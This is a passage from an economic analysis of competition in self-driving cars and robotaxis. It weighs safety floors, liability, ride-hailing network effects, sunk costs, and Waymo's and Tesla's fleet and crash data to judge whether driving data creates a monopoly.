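Waymo's claims should be lower still because its cars rarely cause the crashes they are in. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes.

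How much a company gains from being safer than the floor requires depends on liability law. If the software company has to pay for the crashes its software causes, it bears the cost of harm to people outside the car, which riders would mostly ignore. A supplier with a good safety record could also promise to cover a carmaker's losses from crashes, and a rival with a worse record would find that promise expensive to match.

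Some proposed rules would weaken the reward. *Safety First, Always*, a framework from Families for Safe Streets, an American group of crash victims and their relatives, calls for a compensation fund that the whole industry would pay into. Victims would get money immediately, without having to prove which component failed. Changing Lanes warns that the safest company would pay for the worst one's crashes unless contributions closely reflected each company's risk.

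### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco in 2023. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped all its driverless operations. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

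We can't tell from the crash reports whether Cruise was much less safe than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 38 police-reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operations in 2023 and 16 in Waymo's, but they had no mileage for Cruise. Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor to 22 percent of its driverless crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo's. California also objected to how Cruise described the October crash, so a company with the same car and more candid managers might have survived.

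Avoiding such a shutdown can be worth far more to a company than what riders will pay for safety. At Waymo's estimate of the human rate, human drivers would have about 21 serious-injury crashes over 100 million miles. A system with 80 percent fewer would have about 4, and one with 50 percent fewer would have about 10 or 11. If a company worth $10 billion drives that distance each year, and each of these crashes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the business, its expected annual loss is $42 million with the safer system and $105 million with the other. The difference is 63 cents a mile, about twelve times the value of the lives saved in the earlier example.

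The 1-in-1,000 chance is a guess, but it would have to be about twelve times smaller before the two values matched. This gives companies a reason to go well beyond the legal minimum even if no passenger pays extra. Carmakers also have other products to protect. Hodgson (2025), in *The Potential Winners and Losers Due to Relaxing Autonomous Driving Safety*, reports that American carmakers saw how quickly Cruise collapsed and are very wary of what a crash could do to their brands.

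A leader with a published safety record may survive a crash more easily. After the IIHS study came out, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, said that the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo can offer such data, but most of its competitors can't or choose not to.

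But trust in one robotaxi company also depends on how safe the others are. People who read about a driverless car dragging a pedestrian may decide to avoid all driverless cars, including those of companies that were not involved. The safest company therefore has an honest reason, as well as a selfish one, to want stricter rules for everyone.

### Who gains from a higher floor

The pricing example suggests that the leader should want either a low floor or a very high one. With no floor, its revenue was $52 per potential customer. A floor that the rival could only just meet, by becoming nearly as good as the leader, cut this to $14. A floor that drove the rival out raised it to $56.

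In February 2025, Hodgson expected the new American administration to move towards a lower safety floor. Most developers were then aiming for systems about ten times as reliable as human drivers, which usually meant paying for lidar and backup software. If regulators accepted near-human performance, suppliers of supervised systems could start selling driverless ones without either. Hodgson thought companies could then stand out by being more reliable, because a permit would no longer guarantee high reliability.

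Families for Safe Streets proposed the opposite in June 2026. Under its "Gain and Guard Rule", a company would have to show two things before launching at full commercial scale:

- **Gain.** Its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which it may operate.
- **Guard.** Those rates are no higher than for human drivers in any single operating environment, such as a particular area or type of road.

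Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes and advised on the framework, argues that Waymo already meets the tenfold requirement, so the rule would take nothing from it "except the freedom to backslide". Waymo's figures support this only for the most serious crashes. The 95 percent reduction in these is about nineteenfold, but the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is less than sixfold, and the IIHS's 68 percent reduction in all crashes is about threefold. If regulators applied the rule to deaths, injuries and crashes separately, as its wording suggests, Waymo would fail too.

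The choice of measure could therefore decide who gets a monopoly, or whether anyone does. Waymo might be the only company that meets a tenfold floor for serious injuries alone. No company currently meets a tenfold floor for all injuries, and Waymo would probably be the first to do so. Waymo already meets a fivefold floor for injuries, which would also be easier for its rivals to reach.

To keep a path open for those rivals, the framework would allow systems that are two or four times safer than human drivers to run supervised pilot projects while they improve. A newcomer could keep learning this way, but it would have far less revenue and fewer driverless miles than a company operating at full scale. As in the earlier example of a rival stuck below the floor, that could prolong the leader's temporary monopoly.

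The second half of the rule could also favour a large fleet, because a company would need enough evidence for each environment separately. Deaths are so rare that even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to judge each environment by them. Miller suggests using injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead, because these happen often enough to measure. This would help newcomers most, since they could prove their safety with far fewer miles.

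Miller also says regulators will know the bar is right if some systems clear it and others can't. That seems a poor test, because it ensures that the floor excludes someone but doesn't show whether the lives saved are worth the higher prices and slower expansion that come with fewer competitors. He mentions a study by the research organisation RAND which found that waiting for nearly perfect cars leads to more deaths over thirty years than allowing cars that are only somewhat better than human drivers. A floor that keeps out a system with 80 percent fewer deaths would also lead to more deaths if people went on driving themselves in the meantime.

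A market leader sometimes prefers weaker rules. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) shows that a leader can get a weaker standard by committing to a level of quality before the regulator acts, and that this leaves society worse off. In the paper's model, a standard raises the competitor's quality. In driving, a standard may instead keep competitors out for years, because they can't meet it just by spending more money. An official should therefore ask which companies could meet a proposed floor within a year or two, and be suspicious if only the company recommending it could.

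No regulator sets a minimum quality for search results, so Google can't use a quality floor against Bing. Even a poor search engine can stay in business as long as people use it. Searching is also free, so Google has no price to cut when a rival matches its results. Companies that sell rides or driving software do charge customers, so once several of them clear the same safety floor with similar systems, even one with far more data may have to lower its prices.

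## Separating data from other causes of concentration

Even if extra data gave a company no advantage, self-driving could still end up with one or two firms. *Why tech markets are winner-take-all* (LSE Business Review, 2018), by the marketing professor Patrick Barwise, lists nine reasons why technology markets concentrate, including data, economies of scale, network effects, habit and the ability to attract talented staff. If a company gained a monopoly because its riders had short waits, an official who blamed data might order it to share its recordings without weakening the monopoly.

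### Operating systems and the programs written for them

An operating system such as Windows attracts more users as developers write more programs for it, and developers prefer to write for the system with the most users. Economists call this an indirect network effect because Windows users benefit from each other by attracting developers, whereas telephone users benefit from each other directly.

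If moving a program to another operating system costs $2 million and each sale earns $10, the developer needs 200,000 buyers to break even. That is 2 percent of users on a system with 10 million users, but 20 percent on one with 1 million. Many programs will therefore exist only for the bigger system, even if the smaller one works better. Two phone operating systems survive because Apple's and Google's both have enough users to repay the cost of a second version.

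In *United States v. Microsoft*, Economides criticises the American government's 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft. He calls markets with strong network effects and incompatible technical standards "winner-take-most", because the largest firm's share can be several times the second firm's, which can be several times the third's. If four firms divided a market and each were three times as large as the next, their shares would be 67.5, 22.5, 7.5 and 2.5 percent. Economides argues that such inequality is natural in these markets, so it doesn't show that the leader did anything wrong.

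It doesn't show that the leader behaved well, either. The trial judge found that Microsoft had used its monopoly to harm competitors, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld part of that finding, though it overturned his order to split the company. The government argued that Microsoft saw the Netscape browser as a threat because it ran on several operating systems. If developers had written programs for the browser instead of Windows, users could have left Windows without losing their programs.

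Driving software has little of this protection. As Evans expected, people don't choose a car for its apps. Cars from different makers can also share a road without agreeing on a technical standard. Similar protection could develop among engineers, though. As more carmakers use Nvidia's chips, more outside companies will make sensors and tools that work with them, which will attract more carmakers. That could give Nvidia a strong position in chips while leaving many firms to compete in driving software. Nvidia's position would have little to do with how many hours of driving it has recorded.

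### How more cars shorten waits

Network effects are much stronger in ride-hailing. More cars mean shorter waits, which attract more riders, and more riders make it worthwhile to add cars. Templeton considers this effect the strongest pull towards monopoly in robotaxis.

Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, measured how the number of idle ride-hailing cars nearby affects waiting times in New York. For two months in 2019, Rosaia requested fares and waiting times from two platforms every few seconds, at points across the city, and tracked their idle drivers. After allowing for traffic speed and differences between areas, Rosaia found that doubling the number of idle cars nearby halved the wait.

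The saving in minutes gets smaller each time. The table starts from an illustrative wait of 12 minutes and compares Rosaia's estimate with a simple geometric model, in which cars are scattered at random and the distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cars.

| Idle cars in the area | Wait if doubling the cars halves it | Wait from simple geometry |
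|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 1.5 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 16 | 45 seconds | 3 minutes |

Rosaia estimates that riders value their waiting time at an average of $31 to $46 an hour, depending on the part of New York. At $40 an hour and with the faster decline, going from one idle car to two is worth $4 to a rider, while going from 8 to 16 is worth only 50 cents. A rival with half as many idle cars as the leader therefore has a serious disadvantage in a quiet suburb but hardly any in a busy city centre.

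In New York, the larger platform had about three-quarters of the trips, but its average wait was only slightly shorter, at 3.4 minutes compared with 3.7 on the smaller one. Their fares were almost the same. The larger platform had about 70 percent more idle cars, so the halving rule would predict a much bigger gap in waits, though the rule may not work well for comparing two companies. The smaller platform kept its waits short by having more idle cars for each trip. Its drivers had a passenger 46 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent on the larger one, so it needed 22 percent more driver hours to provide the same amount of passenger travel.

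Uber and Lyft mostly pay drivers by the trip, so drivers bear much of the cost of waiting. A robotaxi company pays for its own idle cars. If a robotaxi costs $12 an hour to keep in service, a 15-minute ride costs the company $5.36 at the larger platform's rate of use and $6.52 at the smaller one's. The $1.16 difference is more than four times the 26 cents that extra safety was worth to a rider in the earlier example.

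Waymo's lead in fleet size hasn't eliminated empty miles. It completed a record 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

### Riders who could switch but usually don't

Multi-homing, or using several competing services side by side, helps a small fleet survive. If every rider checked two apps before each trip, the smaller company would get a customer whenever it had the closer or cheaper car. Carballa Smichowski, in *Is ride-hailing doomed to monopoly?*, concludes that riders can switch easily because new apps are quick to learn.

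But most riders don't switch between companies. *Customers’ Multihoming Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, by Chitla, Cohen and colleagues, covers 1.4 million Uber and Lyft trips taken by 162,000 New York riders in 2018. Only 16.6 percent of the riders used both companies. Many of the others took only one or two trips that year, but even among riders with at least six trips, only 35 percent used both.

A rider might check both apps every time and still always choose Uber, so Chitla and colleagues used riders' responses to prices to estimate how often they compared. For someone who always compares, a $2 increase on their usual app should have the same effect as a $2 cut on the other. The effects differed, and the researchers estimate that even people who used both companies considered both for only 43.4 percent of their trips. Riders were more likely to switch for airport trips and longer rides, when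 comparing prices can save more.

Riders who used both companies took 37 percent of all trips. If they considered both apps for 43.4 percent of those trips, the companies were directly competing for only about one trip in six. As with Google and Bing, people may not switch even when it is easy.

### A separate contest in each city

Carballa Smichowski treats each city as a separate market, because a car in Chicago can't pick up someone in Boston and because local authorities often issue the licences. A company can use the same software in every city it serves, but it must build a dense fleet in each one. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service. A rival with 500 cars could match Waymo's fleet in one of these areas by putting all its cars there, even if Waymo had ten times as many nationwide.

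This difference can help an official tell the effect of data from the effect of density. If better software explains a company's lead, the lead should be similar wherever the software works equally well. If density explains it, the lead should vary with the number of cars nearby. Rosaia's figures show how much local conditions can matter within one city:

| Area | Smaller platform's share of trips | Average wait, larger and smaller platform | Share of time with a passenger, larger and smaller platform |
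|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 34% | 3.4 and 3.6 minutes | 55% and 50% |
| Midtown Manhattan | 24% | 3.5 and 3.7 minutes | 58% and 46% |
| The Bronx | 14% | 3.5 and 4.3 minutes | 51% and 34% |

The smaller platform presumably used the same software in all three areas, so software can't explain why its share was more than twice as high in Brooklyn as in the Bronx. Density may be one reason, and local prices and habits may also matter.

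The test doesn't work yet for robotaxis. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports estimates that robotaxis had 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, but those shares mostly reflect competition with human drivers. The comparison will be useful once several robotaxi companies have large fleets in the same cities.

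Carballa Smichowski expected ride-hailing to become a winner-take-all market, partly because Uber's revenue grew by 10 to 11 times as many dollars as Lyft's between June 2013 and September 2014. But a bigger company adds more dollars even when both grow at the same rate, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two smaller companies, Juno and Via, left the New York market, but Rosaia reports that Uber's and Lyft's shares there stayed near 75 and 25 percent after 2019. Density seems to have left room for only two of the four companies.

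Carballa Smichowski also thought data would help the leader, because a company can use records of past trips to predict where riders will need cars. But trip records are different from driving data, and Uber probably has far more trip records than Waymo.

### Uber as a seller of robotaxi rides

Since giving up its own self-driving programme, Uber has tried to become the place where people book everyone else's robotaxis. Singh (2026) reports in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* that it had more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, including Zoox, by November 2026. If most riders keep opening Uber's app first, Uber will benefit from the network effect, and robotaxi companies will have to compete to supply it with cars. The company with the most driving data might then have the best cars but still have to accept Uber's terms.

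Uber can also handle changes in demand more cheaply. In New York, the larger platform had about three times as many trips an hour between 5 and 9 p.m. as between 1 and 5 a.m. A company with enough robotaxis for the evening has to pay for all of them through the night, whereas Uber can meet the peak with human drivers who then go home.

Waymo is moving away from Uber. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* that Waymo has left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot. Uber is still the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this arrangement a "crapshoot" because riders can't be sure of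 getting a Waymo.

When Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta in 2028, Uber will be free to offer other companies' robotaxis there. Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Investors apparently thought Uber needed Waymo's cars. A better test of that will be how many riders install Waymo's app and how many stay with Uber and take whichever car arrives.

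Keeping its cars off other apps could also protect Waymo from a price war. In Gomez Gelvez's model, two indistinguishable ride-hailing platforms compete until neither makes a profit. Uber's prospects are harder to predict. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* shows in a model that access to self-driving cars lowers a platform's profit if the platform owns the cars and they are expensive, or if individuals own them and they are cheap.

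Riders could get the benefits of a dense fleet without a monopoly if each idle car were available through several apps. Rosaia simulated this for New York and found that it would reduce traffic by 7.5 percent and lower fares. A merger of the two platforms would reduce traffic by about 10 percent, but higher fares would cost riders $82 million a year. Only about 4.5 percent of idle human drivers were available on both apps at once, partly because the apps made it difficult. A robotaxi fleet owner, by contrast, can connect all its cars to several apps. Waymo did this in Nashville, where people can book the same fleet through its own app or Lyft's, according to *Neuer Robotaxi-Coup* (2026).

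### Permits, depots and remote support

Local rules can also concentrate the market. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber is lobbying in Washington, D.C., and New Jersey for rules that would make robotaxis share a platform with human drivers. Uber's New Jersey proposal would require human drivers to provide at least 85 percent of a platform's trips during a three-year pilot. A company with only robotaxis couldn't meet that requirement without a partner such as Uber.

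Waymo, for its part, favours high permit fees for new operators, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. A $5 million fee, for example, would come to $5,000 a car for a fleet of 1,000 but $100,000 a car for a fleet of 50. Each company supports a rule that would hurt its competitors, regardless of how much data they have.

Robotaxi companies also need depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars. Suppose a depot costs $5 million a year and has room for 500 cars. That is $50,000 a car for a fleet of 100 and $10,000 a car for a fleet of 500. A larger fleet needs more depots, so the cost per car would be little lower for a fleet of 5,000. A small company could also share a depot with others or pay a contractor to run one.

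Remote support has a different kind of scale advantage. Cars call for help at unpredictable times, so a company needs more staff than it uses on average. A common rule of thumb is to take the average number of busy staff and add twice its square root:

| Staff busy on average | Staff needed | Staff needed for each one busy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 440 | 1.1 |

These savings also shrink as a fleet grows, but a company can get them by pooling support across all its cities, since the staff can work anywhere. Better software also reduces the number of calls. If the leader spends less per mile on remote support, an investor should check whether its cars need less help or whether it just has more cars.

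### Spending that limits the number of firms

Airbus and Boeing make nearly all the world's large airliners, although airlines buy from both and neither has a network effect like that of Windows. Designing a new airliner costs billions of dollars before the first sale, and the maker can't get that money back if airlines don't want the plane. Economists call this a sunk cost. Advanced chips also have large sunk costs.

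Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why such markets can stay concentrated even as they grow. When sunk costs are fixed by technology, like the cost of the smallest practical factory, a bigger market has room for more firms. But firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, which Sutton calls endogenous sunk costs. If buyers strongly prefer the better product, a bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on quality. Rivals have to match the spending or leave, so the number of firms hardly rises.

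Suppose each firm's profit before development costs is the market's total revenue divided by the square of the number of firms, as in a standard model in which firms choose how much to sell.

| Total revenue over the product's life | Firms if development always costs $1 billion | Firms if development costs rise with the market |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 5 | 5, spending $1 billion each |
| $100 billion | 10 | 5, spending $4 billion each |
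| $400 billion | 20 | 5, spending $16 billion each |

In self-driving, the spending race should last only as long as buyers reward better systems. Robotaxi riders will probably pay little for safety above the legal minimum, so a company that spends $16 billion may not win many of them from one that spends $4 billion. Buyers of private cars are more likely to notice a better system, since one car might drive itself only on motorways while another can also handle city streets and snow. The race could therefore last longer among companies that sell software to carmakers.

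It isn't clear how much a company has to spend to compete. General Motors spent more than three times as much on Cruise as Wayve has raised, yet Cruise failed and Wayve has won contracts with two large carmakers. Neither case shows what it would cost to build a system that can drive almost anywhere without supervision.

If a rival with enough money could get the data or a substitute within a few years, the cost of development limits the number of firms. This can easily look like a data moat, because data is part of that cost. Suppose development costs $5 billion, of which $1 billion is for data, and total revenue is $100 billion. The formula above leaves room for four firms. If the leader had to give its data away, development would cost $4 billion and there would be room for five. Cheaper computing or engineering could have the same effect.

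### Carmakers that want a second supplier

A carmaker can avoid most of the development cost by buying the software. Anderson and Sheldon (2011), in *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure*, extend Sutton's theory to firms that license technology from each other, as developers of genetically modified crops do. They find that licensing makes the market less concentrated than Sutton's theory predicts, but some concentration remains however large the market becomes. Similarly, dozens of car brands might sell self-driving cars using software from three or four developers, and counting only the brands would make the market look more competitive than it was.

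Carmakers have a good reason to keep more than one self-driving developer in business, because a dominant supplier could gain power over them. When IBM designed its first personal computer, it wanted a second source for the processor, and Intel licensed its design to AMD. But IBM let Microsoft sell the operating system to other PC makers, and Microsoft ended up with much more power over the industry than IBM had. To avoid the same outcome, a carmaker may use one supplier for its luxury models and another for its cheaper ones, even if the first has slightly better software.

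Using two suppliers is expensive because engineers have to fit each system to the car's sensors, computer and brakes and then test it. A large carmaker can spread that cost over millions of cars, but a small one may have to choose a single supplier. Changing suppliers halfway through a model's life is also expensive, though a carmaker can choose again for the next model. If only one system worked well enough, carmakers would have to buy it even if they didn't want to depend on its maker.

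Software in private cars also has no equivalent of the waiting-time effect, because owners don't have to wait for a car however many other people use the same software. The table therefore lists robotaxis and private cars separately.

| Market | Main source of advantage | Ease of switching | Local or global | Room for several firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Default placement, habit and data | Easy, but few people try | Mostly global | Little so far |
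| Operating systems | Programs written for the system | Hard, because users may lose programs | Global | Usually one or two large firms |
| Ride-hailing | More cars nearby and less idle time | Easy, but most riders use one app | Local | About two in a large city |
| Robotaxis | Working software, permits and a dense fleet | Easy if several companies serve the city | Local fleets, shared software | Probably several in large cities, fewer in small ones |
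| Self-driving in private cars | Development spending and proof of safety | Hard for drivers. Carmakers can switch with a new model | Mostly global, with national approval | Probably a few suppliers, if several systems work |

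## Testing the judgement against the market so far

Companies have been selling rides in cars with no driver since 2020, so there is now some history to compare with the predictions. Some people who believe in a data moat mean a lead in total miles, which would make Tesla the likely winner, while others mean a lead in driverless miles, which would favour Waymo.

| View | Who should pull ahead | What should happen to latecomers |
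|---|---|---|
| Total miles are a moat | Tesla | They fail, or their systems stay clearly worse |
| Driverless miles are a moat | Waymo | They may launch, but stay less safe and grow slowly |
| Neither is a moat | Any firm with good technology, money and permits | Some start with little data and catch up within a few years |

The third view is the easiest to reconcile with events, because almost any firm could win without contradicting it. It would look doubtful if well-funded rivals kept failing, or if one leader stayed much safer than all the others for years.

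### Fleets, cities and rides

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year. Hong counts 15 American cities and 15 million rides in 2025 (*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026).

In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that Waymo later went eight months without updating its official weekly figure. California's regulator publishes its own count, and Hubbard puts rides there in September at about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above April's peak. Waymo had stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably held the summer figures down.

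Tesla began counting miles without a safety monitor in January 2026. It had driven 380,000 by July 22, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026), and a million by September 3, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). It drove 558,000 in its best week up to October 18, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week from April to June, seven times as many.

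On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include miles with a supervisor on board. If it doesn't, Tesla would have needed to average about 700,000 driverless miles a week since early September, well above its best week up to mid-October. That is possible because the fleet was growing quickly, but the figure shouldn't be compared with Waymo's driverless total until Tesla explains what it counts. Waymo's total had passed 300 million miles by late October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

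The other main operators are smaller or work mostly in China. The figures below come from the companies' own announcements in autumn 2025, so the fleets have probably changed a lot since.

| Operator | Size in autumn 2025 | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | About 50 cars, giving free rides | Las Vegas and San Francisco |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter | 22 cities, most of them in China |
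| Pony.ai | 961 robotaxis | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| WeRide | Nearly 750 robotaxis | China and the Middle East |

### How many robotaxis Tesla has

Published counts of Tesla's fleet conflict because they measure different things. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of driverless cars listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos after an update on November 17, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The Teslas included 773 Cybercabs, which are two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs on November 26, bringing their number to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

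If the number of other Teslas stayed the same, the Texas register then held about 1,840 Tesla robotaxis. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on public sightings, listed only just over 1,300 nationwide in early December. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs. The register probably overstates the working fleet, because some registered cars may not yet carry passengers, and the tracker may understate it, because some working cars may have gone unnoticed.

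Waymo's registrations have a similar problem. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets on September 1, which total about 500 cars in four Texas cities. Eleven weeks later the register listed 1,321 Waymo cars. Waymo may have added many cars by then, but some of the difference is probably cars not yet in service. Tesla's lead on the register therefore doesn't show that it carries more passengers in Texas.

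### How much data each company had at launch

Waymo said in January 2020 that it had driven 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, nearly all with staff on board. That October it opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By the time Tesla started counting driverless miles, its customers had supervised its self-driving software for more than 7 billion miles.

| Company | First launch | Data by then |
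|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless rides for the public, October 2020 | About 20 million test miles |
| Baidu | Paid driverless rides, August 2022 | About 20 million test miles |
| Huawei | Driver assistance for city streets, 2022 | Recordings from test cars, but no customer fleet |
| Tesla | Driverless robotaxis, January 2026 | Over 7 billion supervised miles |
| Nvidia | First production cars with its Alpamayo models, expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | About 115,000 hours, or perhaps 3 million miles |

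Tesla reached the same stage more than five years after Waymo, with roughly 350 times as many miles as Waymo had when it got there. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the firm with the most miles wins. Some data is necessary, but 20 million miles were enough for two companies to start a driverless service in a limited area.

The comparison has limits. The first Phoenix suburbs were easy places to drive, while Tesla was trying to build software for almost any road. The Nvidia row describes driver assistance, where a person is there to catch the system's mistakes. Tesla's whole fleet would produce the hours of driving in that row in about 38 minutes, so the performance of cars using the Alpamayo models will be informative once customers have them.

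Carmakers' choices also indicate how suppliers with little data compare. Mercedes-Benz has arranged to use driver-assistance software from Momenta in China and Nvidia in the United States, and it later signed a contract with Wayve. None of these suppliers started with a fleet like Tesla's. The contracts show that Mercedes engineers consider several systems good enough for driver assistance, but not that any of them can drive without a human driver.

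### What else differs between Tesla and Waymo

Several other differences could explain why Tesla started later:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Start | 2009, as a Google project | 2014, with driver assistance |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Ordinary navigation maps |
| Operating area | 15 cities, including several in California | Mostly Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions |
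| Cars | Bought from other makers and refitted | Built in its own factories |
| Attitude to risk | Tested with paid staff, then opened one area at a time | Had customers supervise unfinished software from 2020 |

Waymo considers lidar and radar indispensable. If it is right, Tesla's extra data may have been making up for missing sensors, and without that data Tesla might have been even later. The amount of data could then still matter between two companies that use the same sensors. The comparison does show that an enormous lead in supervised miles is not enough to overcome all the other differences.

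Money also helps explain Waymo's lead. Waymo raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Few companies could sustain such losses for long, however good their data was.

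### Tesla's growth since January

Between late July and early September, Tesla drove about 100,000 driverless miles a week. By mid-October it was driving more than five times as many. Tesla's supporters predicted this kind of fast expansion and can cite it as evidence against Waymo's "false summit" argument.

Kothari also finds that Tesla's early growth is faster than that of Waymo, which took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. But Waymo spent most of that decade inventing the technology with a small test fleet, and a latecomer benefits from what the first firm has shown to be possible. Tesla can also build cars very quickly. On one day in November, it registered more robotaxis than Waymo had in most of its cities in September.

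In Austin, where both companies operate, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in the week ending October 18, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week in the second quarter. Elon Musk said the race "was never a real contest", but Lambert objects that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's figures from the spring. Waymo had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin by June, whereas Tesla's entire network reached 1 million only in September. Even so, Waymo's head start in Austin didn't stop Tesla from building a service of about the same size there.

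However, high mileage doesn't mean a service is good, because a company can increase its mileage by sending out more cars, even if they drive badly or have nobody in them.

### Early evidence on Tesla's safety

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October, so Waymo is no longer the only company whose crash rate outsiders can estimate. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance.

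If that human rate is right and every mile was driverless, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that Tesla's injury crash rate is less than a third of the human one. At its own published rate, Waymo would have had about two injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, with a 1-in-8 chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with a system that is as safe as Waymo's or somewhat less safe. The record would be much weaker evidence if monitors were on board for some of the miles, and the total does include miles driven in California.

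*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a critic of Tesla, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from federal crash reports. It finds that crashes rose faster than miles driven in 2026 for both Tesla's supervised cars and its robotaxis. For the supervised cars, non-highway crashes in which an airbag opened rose by 186 percent to 414 in the first nine months of the year.

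A rising crash rate among Tesla's supervised cars counts against the expectation that safety improves automatically as miles accumulate, but the rate could rise even while the software improves. The share of supervised miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 percent, and drivers may pay less attention as the software gets better.

If Tesla's robotaxis turn out to be about as safe as Waymo's, driverless miles can't give a company much protection against competitors, because Waymo had nearly 90 times as many of them as Tesla by June. That result wouldn't show whether Tesla's supervised miles were responsible or whether any company with good engineers could have done the same.

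### Waymo's record city by city

Comparing Waymo's cities tests one part of the argument more cleanly, because the cars have similar sensors and software but have driven very different distances in each city. The table uses Waymo's figures through June 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
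| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers isn't larger where it has driven more. Atlanta has less than a tenth of Phoenix's miles but a bigger reduction. The Atlanta figure is based on only about seven injury crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 74 to 95 percent, but even the low end is at least as good as in Phoenix. The cities where Waymo started earlier also include miles driven with older software, which may make their averages look worse.

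So Waymo doesn't need a lot of local data to drive safely in a new city. That helps it expand, but a rival that learns to drive well in one place could expand the same way. The table can't show whether Waymo would be as safe in Atlanta without its 260 million miles from elsewhere.

Waymo's driving also seems to be still improving. In California its reported collisions, which include the lightest contact, fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter to 6 in the third. Some of the fall may come from easier driving, because more of the miles were driven without passengers and freeway driving resumed. The cars needed remote help about once every 200 miles, no less often than before. If more driverless data is improving Waymo's software, the benefit appears in the collision rate but not in how often the cars need help.

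### China's many competitors

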